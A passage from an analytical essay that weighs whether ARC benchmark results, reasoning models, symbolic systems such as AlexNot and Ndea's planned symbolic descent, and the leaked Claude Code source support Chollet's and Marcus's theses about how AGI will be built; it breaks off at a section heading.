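Chollet attributed the jump to o3's ability to combine programs in new ways. He described an ordinary language model as a store of millions of small programs learned from human text. A prompt retrieves the program that fits, which works well for familiar tasks but badly for new ones, because they require new combinations. He thought o3 could find these by searching "over the space of possible Chains of Thought", guided by the base model, which made it "a form of deep learning-guided program search". Two months earlier, he had recommended the same approach as the way to beat ARC.

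Chollet named two ways o3 differed from what he had envisioned. The first was that its programs were instructions in ordinary language, so no computer could run them on the task to check whether they worked. Another model had to judge them, and its judgement might fail on unfamiliar problems. This objection is fair, but less serious for ARC than it sounds, because the puzzle gives the correct output for every example. The model can compare its own result with that output, and only the steps in between are unreliable.

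The second difference, according to Chollet, was that AlphaZero had learned Go by itself, while o3 could not learn the skill that way and depended on reasoning that human experts had written or labelled. He gave no source for this. The training procedure described above needs problems with checkable answers. Developers can add human examples of good reasoning, but the procedure doesn't require them.

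### What OpenAI disclosed and what Chollet inferred

Chollet introduced this explanation with the words "we can only speculate". The established facts were the scores, the number of samples, the amount of text and OpenAI's use of 75 percent of ARC's public training puzzles to train the model. ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell objected that a solver "should not need much specific 'training'" and proposed trying such models on variants of the puzzles and on the same concepts in other settings.

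The six-sample run used 33.5 million fragments of text on 100 puzzles, and the 1,024-sample run used 5.7 billion, which is roughly 56,000 per sample in both cases. The extra computation therefore produced more attempts of about the same length. Almost all of the tens of millions of fragments used on a single puzzle came from these repeated attempts, although Chollet attributed them to a search through an enormous number of paths, including backtracking.

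ARC Prize did not say how the system reduced 1,024 attempts to an answer. It may have used the evaluator model that Chollet supposed, or a simple vote. If 30 percent of attempts produced the right grid and no wrong grid appeared in more than 10 percent, the right grid would get about 307 of 1,024 votes and any other grid at most about 102. With six attempts, the right grid would not appear at all about 12 percent of the time. A vote can therefore explain why more samples led to a higher score, without any tree of partial solutions.

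OpenAI's staff described the models much more plainly. Nat McAleese, a researcher there, wrote on the day of the announcement that o1 was "just an LLM trained with RL" and that o3 came from scaling up reinforcement learning further. Kowatek's *OpenAI’s o3 shows remarkable progress on ARC-AGI, sparking debate on AI reasoning* quotes him and two outsiders who tended to agree. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI thought both models could be "just the forward passes from one language model". Denny Zhou, who worked on reasoning at Google DeepMind, called combining search with reinforcement learning a "dead end" and admired language models for generating their thoughts in sequence without it.

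McAleese was in a position to know, and the statement makes a tree search built into the model unlikely. It doesn't cover what happened to the samples in the ARC test, where some selection took place outside the individual chains. The AlphaZero-like search remained Chollet's guess. Others also had the impression that o3 was a new kind of machine. After reading Chollet's account, the software developer Simon Willison doubted that o3 still qualified as a language model, though McAleese's description suggests that it did.

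Chollet remarked that the result "proves that architecture is everything". As he said, a bigger GPT-4 would not have produced these scores, but the change McAleese reported was in training.

The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model, with less computation available and no direct training on ARC. *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (ARC Prize, 2025) reports that it scored 41 percent on ARC-AGI-1 at low reasoning effort and 53 percent at medium, and below 3 percent on ARC-AGI-2 at either setting. Systems that wrote a single chain of thought had usually reached only about 30 percent on ARC-AGI-1, so ARC Prize suspected that o3 used a better sampling method, but again had no information about one. Chollet had already said in January 2025 that passing ARC-AGI-1 showed "non-zero fluid intelligence" but little about how much.

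### From under 1 percent to 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3

A year later Chollet still saw a firm limit. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) wrote that the reasoning of the best models "remains fundamentally constrained to knowledge coverage", meaning that it works where their training has supplied the relevant knowledge. Results on ARC-AGI-3, which gives models games without explaining them, at first seemed to confirm this. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 percent on the semi-private games and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 percent.

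ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 replays and reasoning records to find out why. Most often, a model noticed what an action did but never turned this into a rule for the game. In one game, Opus knew by its fourth step that one action rotated a container and by its sixth that another poured paint, but it did not work out that it should rotate the container before pouring. Models also mistook games for ones they knew, as when GPT-5.5 played a game about combining keys as if it were Breakout.

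Winning a level could also mislead a model. Opus finished the first level of another game in 37 actions while working from the false theory that a click teleported its character. The error didn't prevent it from finishing that level, but Opus built on it in the second level and never recovered. According to ARC Prize, Opus compressed its observations into a confident but false theory, while GPT-5.5 hardly compressed them at all. In a game of mirrored movement, GPT-5.5 identified the mirror effect but then considered Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. These observations about GPT-5.5 come from a special run that asked for more explanation, because the scored run did not return its reasoning.

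In program-search terms, the models could propose rules but could not retain a good one. The test harness was part of the reason. In July OpenAI found that it discarded a model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time from its past moves and a few brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. Keeping the reasoning and summarizing old material instead of deleting it raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent and cut the text it produced to about a sixth. ARC Prize replied, according to The Decoder, that it excluded provider-specific settings from its official scores to keep comparisons fair.

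By September, ARC Prize was publishing both kinds of result. The table gives GPT-6 Astra's scores on the semi-private games with the standard harness and with one that preserves the model's reasoning. Costs are for the whole run, in thousands of dollars.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard | Score, reasoning preserved | Cost, standard | Cost, reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 49.8 | 23.5 |
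| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 38.2 | 21.3 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 48.1 | 19.3 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 40.7 | 18.8 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 37.3 | 18.1 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 26.1 | 17.3 |

At high effort, preserving the reasoning raised the score from 54.8 to 99.9 percent and cut the cost by more than half, so extra computation cannot explain the difference. The second harness added memory, but it contained no rule engine, simulator or anything else that checked hypotheses for the model.

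Memory explains only part of the improvement. GPT-5.5 and Astra both played under what ARC Prize called its standard harness, where the best score rose from 0.43 to 62.7 percent in a few months.

Astra also learned the games from very little experience. With its reasoning preserved and effort set to maximum, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer per level on average. The baseline excludes people who gave up on a level. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI in this way even after AI could finish the games.

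Astra's notes give some idea of how it did this. Astra wrote out the mechanics of a game as logical rules and used a shorthand that it made up as it went along. One plan reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", a sequence of changes to two mechanisms identified by their colour numbers. Another note gives the turn, the player's coordinates, what the player is carrying and which way it is facing. ARC Prize had seen such notes from other models but found Astra's unusually precise and dense. It called the shorthand algebraic but short of a full programming language.

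This is what one would hope to see if a model were building programs in its own text, and it clearly improves on the spring, when models identified effects but did not connect them. But notes record a model's conclusions and omit most of the reasoning behind them. ARC Prize cannot read the preserved reasoning behind the 99.9 percent result, so the shorthand is evidence about Astra's rules but only indirect evidence that it searched for them.

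Other companies' models soon did about as well. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46 percent on 13 October, followed in November by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72 percent and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100 percent. Argon's score also depended on memory. In the results ARC Prize released in December, Argon scored 49.8 percent under the standard harness, compared with 70.3 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and a leading 81.2 percent for Fable 5.2.

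Success on the older grid puzzles did not guarantee success on the newer games. Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7 percent on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55 percent on ARC-AGI-3 in the same month. The high scores on ARC-AGI-3 also don't fully rule out knowledge coverage as an explanation. The semi-private games are unpublished, but companies can build similar games and train models on them, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much of this training a model received.

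### The computation and where it came from

Chollet can reasonably read this record as a vindication. He said that a system must assemble a new program for each new task, and that retrieving old ones would never be enough. Models that answered without extended reasoning failed on ARC-AGI-1, even after an enormous increase in scale. Scores rose once models began to propose and revise rules while working on a puzzle, and on ARC-AGI-3 the best models wrote those rules in nearly symbolic form.

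The weak point is how broadly the word "search" is used. A chain of thought that tests five ideas differs greatly from a program that tests millions, and if every correction in a text counts as program search, then so does nearly any careful thinking. Written reasoning could also help by giving the network somewhere to store intermediate results. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by letting a model write as much as before but preventing it from abandoning a rule once it had proposed one. If search explains the benefit, the score should fall sharply.

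Defenders of the narrow thesis have an equally good case. OpenAI took a language model and scaled up reinforcement learning on its reasoning, which is what the thesis says to do. If McAleese's description is complete, nobody gave the model a set of primitives, a search algorithm or a rule for preferring short programs. Even *ARC-AGI-3*, the benchmark's own technical paper, treats reasoning at test time as a second scaling paradigm after pretraining. The objection is that a network designed without symbolic components may still do symbolic work once trained, and Astra's notes suggest that some of what it does is symbolic.

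The two readings are compatible because Chollet's concerns the computation a system performs when it meets a new problem, while the prosaic one concerns how the system came to perform it. Someone doing long division carries out an exact algorithm whether they were taught the steps or worked them out from examples, and an observer could not tell which by watching.

A system can combine search and learning in any way. AlphaGo uses a search procedure that engineers wrote. When its network plays alone, it uses learned judgement without search. A program that follows a fixed table of hand-written responses neither searches nor learns. On the most natural interpretation, a reasoning model searches because it learned to do so in training.

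This interpretation would contradict a stronger claim from each camp. Chollet had expected a solution with programs that a computer could run, and Knoop had expected an outsider to find it, but neither happened on the semi-private games. In the other camp, the "amortized" reinforcement learning of the 2023 blog post was supposed to finish the search for good actions during training, but a model that spends thousands of words ruling out hypotheses about one game does much of that search afterwards.

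### Three tests with no engine to switch off

Whether these systems pass the ingredient test depends a little on what counts as a new ingredient. Neural language models, gradient descent and reinforcement learning from a score all existed in 2016, and Christiano had left the network's architecture open. Rewarding a language model for the answers at the end of its own written reasoning was a new combination of these methods. Chollet called o3 "new territory" and concluded that further progress was "about new ideas". But Christiano's standard was a new idea about how intelligence works, and rewarding written reasoning is closer to a way of using existing methods. With 2016 as the cutoff, the systems pass on all but the strictest reading.

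These models pass the learning test more clearly than the other hybrids. Gradient descent produced their ability to form a rule, follow it and abandon it. What a model finds out about a particular game stays in its notes and preserved reasoning, and both can be discarded when the game ends. The result would change only if the notes accumulated across tasks until they held most of what the system knew.

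Limiting the model's reasoning is the obvious substitute for the removal test. With its reasoning effort set to low instead of maximum, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 84.0 percent instead of 89.0 on ARC-AGI-1, and 46.0 percent instead of 61.4 on the harder ARC-AGI-2. The extra reasoning mattered more on the harder puzzles. The low setting still allows some reasoning, so these drops understate what the model would lose without any.

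With its memory preserved, Astra scored 96.7 percent even with effort set to "none". That run cost $23,457, compared with $17,332 at maximum effort, so the setting apparently shifted computation to other parts of the run rather than removing it. Astra may have taken more actions or written more between them. The score is therefore not strong evidence against the importance of reasoning.

Removing the memory lowered scores far more. GPT-6 Astra's best score was about 37 points lower in the harness without memory than in the one with it, and GPT-6.2 Astra's was about 30 points lower. The narrow thesis predicts that the gap will shrink in this way if memory is a crutch, but two models are too few to show a trend, and one score was already at its ceiling, so the gap could only shrink. Memory is also a doubtful target for the test because it held the network's own reasoning, which even the strict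 reading of the narrow thesis allows.

An AGI built this way would therefore confirm the broad thesis and both the strict and loose readings of the narrow one. Chollet would still have been right that it had to put together new programs for new problems. He would have been wrong only if he meant that engineers had to build the part that puts them together. ARC Prize does not regard Astra as such an AGI, because the games are deterministic and have fixed goals. The organization's next benchmark, planned for early 2027, is meant to test whether AI can come up with genuinely new ideas. If reasoning models stopped improving on it while a system with a built-in program search kept improving, the strict narrow thesis would be in doubt.

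## Learning programs without gradient descent

Reasoning models learned to search by being trained with gradient descent. Chollet's company, Ndea, is looking for a learning method that doesn't depend on it. "We are trying to build a new branch of machine learning", Chollet said in a podcast interview that Ndea quoted on 3 April 2026. He described it as an alternative to deep learning and called its central method "symbolic descent".

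### What Ndea has made public

Gradient descent fits a neural network to data much like bending a curve until it passes close to a set of points. Ndea wants to replace the network with a symbolic model, such as a short program or a set of logical rules, and to find the smallest one that explains the data. According to Summify's summary of Y Combinator's interview *How François Chollet Is Building A New Path To AGI* (2026), Chollet expects such models to need less data, run more efficiently and generalize better. But symbolic models have no slope for gradient descent to follow, so Ndea needs another way to improve them, which it calls symbolic descent.

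The purpose of symbolic descent is public, but how it works is not. Ndea's posts from the first half of 2026 contain no algorithm or benchmark score. Most advertise jobs or episodes of *Abstract Synthesis*, its podcast about program-synthesis papers.

The guests give some idea of the company's interests. Stephen Muggleton founded inductive logic programming, which learns logical rules from examples and known facts. Céline Hocquette, who works at Ndea, discussed relational decomposition, which breaks each example into separate facts and looks for relations between them. In a puzzle that mirrors a grid, for instance, the system could look for a rule that links the colour of each output cell to that of one input cell, instead of a chain of operations on the whole grid. In *Research Positions in Program Synthesis at Ndea*, a message to a mailing list, Hocquette (2026) described the company's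 goal as combining "logic-based reasoning with guided search" and confirmed that the company works on ARC.

Neural networks would still guide the search. In its job advert *Technical Staff*, Ndea seeks people to train models that make structured search "more efficient and reliable". The description of the result as an alternative to deep learning therefore probably refers to where the system would keep its knowledge. A network would learn by gradient descent which programs to try, while the programs would hold what the system had learned about the world. Ndea's descriptions don't specify how much lasting knowledge the network would also hold.

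Ndea rates its chance of success as "low, but not zero" on its home page, and Summify reports that Chollet put it at around 10 to 15 percent.

### Finding the shortest description

Ndea's preference for small models comes from minimum description length, the principle DreamCoder uses to select what to save in its library. The same principle applies to choosing between explanations of a list of numbers.

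Suppose a list contains 100 whole numbers between 0 and 1,023. Each takes 10 bits to store, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024, so the whole list takes 1,000 bits. The list starts 3, 10, 17, 24 and keeps rising by 7, except that every tenth number is 0.

The rule "start at 3 and keep adding 7" might take 40 bits, with 20 for the instruction and 10 for each of its two numbers. The ten zeros break this rule, so the description has to list them as exceptions. Each exception takes 7 bits for its position and 10 for its value, and the number of exceptions takes another 7. Adding "but every tenth number is 0" to the rule might take 30 more bits, and it leaves no exceptions to list.

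| Description | Bits for the rule | Bits for the rest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The numbers themselves | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| "Start at 3 and keep adding 7" | 40 | 177 | 217 |
| The same, "but every tenth number is 0" | 70 | 7 | 77 |

The principle selects the third description, which also predicts how the list would continue. If only one number had been 0, listing it as an exception would have taken 17 bits, fewer than the 30 for a longer rule, so the zero would have counted as an error rather than as part of the pattern.

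These lengths depend on the language the rules are written in. A language with a ready-made instruction for "every tenth" might need only 5 extra bits. For a very long list the difference hardly matters, but an ARC puzzle has only a few examples, so the designer of the language strongly influences which rule is shortest. In Chollet's formula for intelligence, that influence would count among the system's priors.

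Minimum description length also gives no method for finding the best description. There are 2⁷⁷ (about 1.5 × 10²³) strings of 77 bits, and a computer testing a million per second would need almost five billion years to try them all.

Gradient descent avoids this kind of problem by starting with a poor answer and improving it in small steps. For symbolic rules, small steps may give no sign of progress. "Start at 3 and keep adding 6" gets only the first number right, so it needs 99 exceptions and 1,730 bits. "Start at 3 and keep adding 5" also needs 1,730 bits, so the score doesn't show that 6 is closer to the right answer. Recording the size of each error would help, because small errors take fewer bits than large ones. It is much less obvious how to tell whether "slide" or "rotate" is closer to "mirror". To work like gradient descent, symbolic descent would need a general way to tell which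 changes to a program lead towards a better one.

### AlexNot, a solver with no neural network

Case and Danger built AlexNot without deep learning to find out what deep learning is missing. For each ARC puzzle, AlexNot searches for programs that compress the examples well, trading off a program's length against its errors. Hand-written pattern matchers guide this evolutionary search, a role Ndea gives to a neural network. The matchers encode the Core Knowledge that ARC puzzles assume. For example, one might detect that a shape has changed colour but kept its outline, and propose a recolouring step.

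AlexNot also keeps many programs instead of only the best one, and uses them to approximate a probability distribution over answers. Under minimum description length, each extra bit in a program's description halves its weight. If the only two candidate programs predict different grids and have descriptions of 40 and 42 bits, the first has four times the weight of the second, so its answer has a probability of 80 percent.

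AlexNot scored 13.33 percent (16 out of 120) on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using 30 seconds of processor time and $0.000035 per puzzle. Case and Danger call this on par with the top three contest entries of 2025. ARC Prize lists those entries at 24.0, 16.5 and 12.6 percent, so AlexNot is level only with third place, though the contest used different puzzles.

The difference in cost is much larger. The 2025 entries cost about $0.20 a puzzle, more than 5,000 times as much as AlexNot. Case and Danger's figure for AlexNot implies that an hour of processor time costs less than half a cent, which is low, but even if it cost ten times that, AlexNot would still be over 500 times cheaper. That figure leaves out the work of writing the pattern matchers, where people supplied much of the knowledge, as they did with the 42 image functions that won the 2020 contest.

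AlexNot solved some puzzles that a neural system missed. On the contest hardware, it took less than five minutes to run on all 240 hidden puzzles, while an entry such as Frieder's could run for twelve hours. That left time to run NVARC as well, and the combination reached 31.53 percent, compared with 24.03 percent for NVARC alone.

The gain of 7.5 points is about nine puzzles in a set of 120. If AlexNot also solved 13.33 percent of the hidden puzzles, more than half of the puzzles it solved were ones NVARC had failed. If the two systems' successes had been independent, the combination would have reached about 34 percent, so they overlapped only a little more than chance would predict. This calculation is rough because NVARC's score is from the private puzzles and the combined score may come from a different hidden set.

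Both scores are now far below the best. Yi-Chia Chen won the 2026 ARC Prize contest with 91.25 percent, almost three times the combined score and nearly seven times AlexNot's. AlexNot is good evidence that symbolic search can use very little compute and can solve puzzles that a weak network fails to solve, but nobody has shown that its method works on the other 87 percent of puzzles. Case and Danger call the project a proof of concept and do not want the field to return to purely symbolic AI.

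Outside puzzles, a variant of the method called AlexNot-ODE rediscovered known differential equations in physics, the life sciences and business from a few noisy measurements over time. Such equations suit a search for short descriptions. Newton's law of cooling, for instance, is dT/dt = −k(T − A), where T is an object's temperature, A is the temperature of its surroundings and k is a constant. An AGI would also need to recognize things like cats, whose appearance may have no comparably short description.

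Chollet's argument suggests that symbolic systems should handle puzzles that combine familiar rules in new ways better than neural networks do. Results up to early 2026 give this little support. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* compares 82 approaches and finds that program synthesis, neurosymbolic systems and neural networks all scored between a third and a half as high on ARC-AGI-2 as on ARC-AGI-1.

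### Small networks trained on the puzzles alone

Defenders of deep learning can also question the claim that gradient descent needs a lot of data. The large language models that now lead on ARC are poor evidence either way, because they were trained on a large part of the internet. A better test is a network that starts from random parameters and is trained on little besides the puzzles.

Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes such a network, a small transformer trained for an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. Vakde turns each pair of grids into a sequence of symbols, and the network learns to predict each symbol from the ones before it. It trains on the training puzzles and on the examples in the evaluation puzzles, with the test answers hidden. Each puzzle also has its own set of learned numbers, which can encode what is particular to its rule while the rest of the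 network learns what the puzzles have in common.

Vakde's network solved 44 percent of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles after seeing only about a thousand puzzles in all. The total cost of 67 cents comes to less than a fifth of a cent for each of the 400 evaluation puzzles. AlexNot was almost 50 times cheaper per puzzle on a different benchmark, but it needed pattern matchers that people had written for this kind of task. Vakde's network had much less built in, mainly a way of representing positions that suits pairs of two-dimensional grids.

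Other small networks have done about as well. The Tiny Recursive Model, for example, matches Vakde's score. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's paper on the model won ARC Prize's top paper award in 2025.

A network trained in this way is also compressing data. If it gives the correct next symbol a probability p, an efficient code can store that symbol in −log₂ p bits, which is one bit for a probability of 1/2 and ten bits for 1/1,024. The usual training error is the average of this quantity, up to a constant factor, so gradient descent shortens the description of the puzzles. A full count must include the network itself, and storing millions of parameters could take far more space than storing the puzzles. CompressARC, the 76,000-parameter network that trains on one puzzle at a time, accounts for this space. Minimum description length therefore supports choosing programs over networks only if programs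 give shorter descriptions that can be found in practice.

Vakde's network solved only 7 percent of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, about half of AlexNot's score and a steeper fall than most approaches had. Vakde regards learning from little data as the most important problem in AI and built the network partly to find out how far present methods could go. Vakde says the next step is to look for new ideas that go further. The result still weakens any claim that gradient descent cannot learn from a small number of puzzles, but it leaves open whether symbolic methods will eventually do it much better.

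### Success by this route and the two theses

AlexNot easily passes the ingredient test, because researchers were evolving programs and using minimum description length long before 2016. It clearly fails the learning test, because it has no network in which to learn anything. If a larger AlexNot became an AGI, known methods would have been enough, but deep learning would have played no part, which would count against the broad thesis.

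Whether Ndea passes the ingredient test depends on what symbolic descent turns out to be. It would pass if it were a careful combination of logic programming, evolution and guided search, all of which existed in 2016, but fail if it were a new general principle for improving programs step by step. Trying every program in order of length would need no new idea, but it would take too much computation to be practical, and a practical replacement could well require a new idea.

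Ndea's system fails the learning test if most of its lasting knowledge is in symbolic models, as Ndea seems to plan. Summify reports Chollet's view that an AGI might consist of fewer than 10,000 lines of code working on a large knowledge base. An AGI whose guiding network held most of the knowledge would be closer to AlphaProof and would support the broad thesis.

The removal test can be run on either component of the combined contest entry. Removing AlexNot lowers the score by about 7.5 points, and removing NVARC lowers it by about 18. AlexNot would probably matter less alongside a much stronger network. Even if it solved 13.33 percent of the puzzles that Chen's system missed, it would add only 1.2 points. For Ndea's system, a more useful experiment would be to replace the trained network with a simple hand-written guide. If performance barely changed, most of the system's ability would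 come from symbolic learning, whereas a collapse would mean that the system still needed deep learning.

An AGI that learned without gradient descent would not by itself disprove either thesis. Each thesis is that a particular method is enough to reach AGI, and another method's success would not prove that this one would have failed. But people also use the theses to predict how AGI will arrive, and those predictions would be wrong. If Ndea, with a team of about 15, succeeded while companies with far more money were still stuck, that would be strong evidence against the theses themselves. The evidence would be much weaker if language models reached the same level a few months later.

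Another high score on ARC would no longer be strong evidence for the method, since language models already do so well there. Ndea would need to compare its system with neural networks on tasks new to both, giving each the same examples and a similar amount of computing power. It would also need to show that symbolic descent can find models hundreds or thousands of steps long, because AlexNot's puzzles and equations have short answers. Finally, it would need to show that the method works on raw data. One test would be learning to recognize handwritten digits from a few examples of each, since Chollet himself uses that task to show where programs are weak.

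### If AI agents find the method

An AI might discover symbolic descent before Ndea does. Claude already helped Case and Danger with their code and research. Some recent experiments go further and use a language model in place of gradient descent.

Toumbourou (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming builds neural networks like a 1990s researcher*, asked Claude Fable 5.2 to write code that sets all 5,994 parameters of a small network for recognizing handwritten digits. The rules forbade fitting, regression and searching. After each attempt, Claude received the network's error, its accuracy and a table of which digits it had confused, and could then revise the code. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, GPT-6 Astra built a network for playing Go and improved it by playing practice games, studying its losses and editing the parameters. Toumbourou suggests calling this cycle "LLM Descent".

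Neither model seems to have invented a new principle. Toumbourou examined the two networks and found that both relied on hand-crafted techniques of the kind researchers used in the 1990s, before the rise of deep learning. The models used these techniques in place of gradient descent, though they had learned them through gradient descent during their own training.

If an agent that fell short of AGI found a working form of symbolic descent, and this supplied what was missing, a defender of the narrow thesis could argue that scaling language models had still been enough because it produced the inventor. But AI already writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, so by that reasoning nearly any future AGI would confirm the narrow thesis, including one with no neural network in it. Applying the learning test to the finished system is more informative. If the system kept learning new things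 after its builders had removed every network, then deep learning had helped to invent the AGI but was not what made it work.

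## Who may claim the credit, and by what standard

People already argue over the credit for systems that fall well short of AGI. Gary Marcus has called for hybrids of neural networks and symbols since his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*, and he believes AI companies have quietly adopted the idea. His main example is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Whether he is right depends partly on how Claude Code works and partly on how broadly one defines "neurosymbolic" and "prosaic".

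### A prediction from 2001

In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus (2025) traces his case to three ideas in the book. A mind needs variables, so that a rule such as y = 3x + 2 works for any x. It needs structured representations, in which "horse rides astronaut" and "astronaut rides horse" mean different things. It also needs separate records for individuals, so that it does not apply a fact about one person to similar people. Marcus warned that networks without such records would overgeneralize, and he attributes the falsehoods that language models invent to this problem. In 2018 he described deep learning as "one tool among many" and proposed integrating it with symbolic systems.

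Some leading deep learning researchers rejected this. In 2015 Geoffrey Hinton compared symbols to the luminiferous aether, which physicists once wrongly believed carried light. Three years later he said that recent progress had come from data and not from "people putting programs inside".

In 2023 OpenAI introduced a code interpreter that let its language models run Python, which Marcus regards as putting programs inside the system. He also cites evidence that this helps. Researchers at Apple asked language models to solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving rings between pegs, without using code, and the models failed with eight rings. Another group got much better results by letting models such as o3 write programs to solve the puzzle. At the launch of xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025, a chart showed that tools greatly improved the model's score on the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, while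 extra computation alone brought diminishing gains.

The strongest case for crediting Marcus is that he made a prediction decades in advance, prominent opponents called it a mistake, and companies later got better results by doing what he had recommended. He thinks a neurosymbolic design is probably "necessary but not sufficient" for AGI, and he doesn't claim that these results settle how to reach it.

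### What makes Claude Code work

At the end of March 2026, Anthropic accidentally released about half a million lines of Claude Code's source code. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) quotes the company blaming human error in packaging the release.

In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus said the leak proved that Claude Code was neurosymbolic. He described print.ts as the program's central "kernel", 3,167 lines long. By his account, it consists largely of IF-THEN rules, with 486 branch points and 12 levels of nesting, inside a deterministic loop that the founders of symbolic AI would have recognized. "Claude Code isn't better because of scaling", he wrote. "It's better because it is neurosymbolic." In a post on X, he also counted 53 symbolic tools and 500,000 lines of symbolic code.

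Others who examined the code place its centre elsewhere. According to *Inside Claude Code*, print.ts handles the mode in which Claude Code runs without its interactive screen. 0xlumos, in *Inside Claude Code's Source Code*, locates the core loop in query.ts, which Claude Code uses with or without that screen. Tech Trenches' *The Snake That Ate Itself* presents a 3,167-line function as an example of bad engineering, and Marcus himself calls the symbolic code "a mess".

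It matters more whether all this code makes the agent better at its work. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), from the evaluation organization METR, compared Claude Code with ReAct, a simple loop in which a model acts, sees the result and acts again. It measured each agent's time horizon, which is roughly how long a human would need for tasks that the agent completes half the time. With Claude Opus 4.5 in both harnesses, Claude Code did better in 50.7 percent of random resamplings of the results, practically a tie. But the agents worked without human help, and people mostly use Claude Code interactively.

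In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) studied the source code of eleven harnesses. The smallest, mini-SWE-agent, has about 100 lines. Its scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing problems in real software, are in the same range as those of harnesses a thousand times larger. The scores are self-reported and come from different models and dates, so the comparison is rough. Barbaste and colleagues conclude that the larger harnesses mainly add safety, recovery from errors, cost control and room for extensions.

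Some comparisons show a larger effect. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers, switching from the benchmark's own harness to Claude Code nearly doubled Opus 4.5's accuracy. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* reports differences of at most 8 percentage points between harnesses running the same model, but up to a 40-fold difference in tokens per solved task.

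Even mini-SWE-agent lets its model run any program from a command line. Its scores cast doubt on the importance of a large harness, but they don't test the value of running code, which is the stronger part of Marcus's case. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) provides some evidence of that value. When Opus 4.6 could write code to filter its tools' output, its accuracy on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, rose from 45.3 to 61.6 percent.

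Better models mattered at least as much. In another BrowseComp comparison, where models could summarize their earlier work to save space, Sonnet 4.5 scored 43 percent and Opus 4.6 scored 84 percent with the same set-up. Changing the model added 41 points, compared with about 16 from letting a model filter results with code. The two experiments differ, so the comparison is rough, but the figures make it hard to credit Claude Code's success to symbols rather than better networks.

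Anthropic also found that parts of a harness became unnecessary as models improved. Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as it neared the limit of its context window, so engineers added a rule that cleared the context. Opus 4.5 didn't do this, so the rule became "dead weight". According to ayushjj's *Scaffolding is tech debt against the next model*, Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, estimates that such additions extend a model's capability by perhaps 10 to 20 percent in a given area, and says the alternative is to wait for the next model.

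### The replies to Marcus

Some critics say that running a language model's code was an obvious next step that supporters of scaling had expected. In the online discussion *o3 and Grok 4 accidentally vindicate neurosymbolic AI*, a commenter called Marcus's claim a "surrender" and said that if giving a model Python was a victory for his side, the big companies had been winning since 2022.

Marcus answers that leaders of the field had rejected the idea, and Hinton's remarks support him. In another post on X, Marcus said he sees the companies' use of such tools as a success for his view, not a failure by the companies. But Hinton objected to building symbols into an intelligent system, which is different from letting the system use them. A person can use a calculator without having one in their head, and a neural network could use symbolic tools in the same way.

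The harder problem was to produce a language model whose programs were worth running. Swarat Chaudhuri, who works on neurosymbolic programming, said in a magazine article titled *Neurosymbolic AI* (not the 2020 survey of the same name) that networks make mistakes that look small but are "a huge deal" in code. He doubted that even optimists expected a language model to design an operating system soon, if ever. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. Marcus can claim some credit for recommending the combination, but the programs improved largely because of training better networks.

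Critics also object that ordinary software around a model is not a theory of intelligence. Browning and LeCun made a related point in *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence* (2022), where they dismissed as "semantics" the question of whether the code that implements a deep learning system makes it a hybrid. Marcus replies that the rules in print.ts match patterns, the task networks are supposed to do best. He thinks Anthropic used exact rules because it could not trust a language model to get the patterns right.

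That may be true, but programmers also choose exact rules because they run fast and take little compute. More importantly, Marcus's 2001 theory was about how a mind represents variables, relations and individuals. A rule that decides how to process an incoming message doesn't represent any of these for the model. A program that the model writes to solve an equation does use variables, so the interpreter is a much better example of Marcus's theory than the file he singled out.

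Other critics accuse Marcus of retreating from the bold claim that deep learning was the wrong approach to the modest one that it benefits from tools. He calls the first claim a "strawman", and his 2018 proposal to integrate deep learning with symbolic methods supports him. He also hasn't exaggerated what hybrids can do. He wrote in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* that they are "not a panacea" and that Claude Code still makes plenty of mistakes. He regards combining networks and symbols as the first of four steps, and the remaining three are better knowledge, reasoning and models of the world.

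Marcus now accepts weaker evidence as vindication. In July 2025 he wrote that AI needed much closer integration than "a mere bolt-on", that keeping language models at the core might be a mistake, and that code agents "inevitably fall apart" on complex tasks that require reasoning. Claude Code has a language model at its core and tools attached to it, yet he called it a "massive vindication". His prediction about code agents also looks weaker now, because the agents that resolved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 could run code as they worked.

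### LeCun's objection and the missing slope

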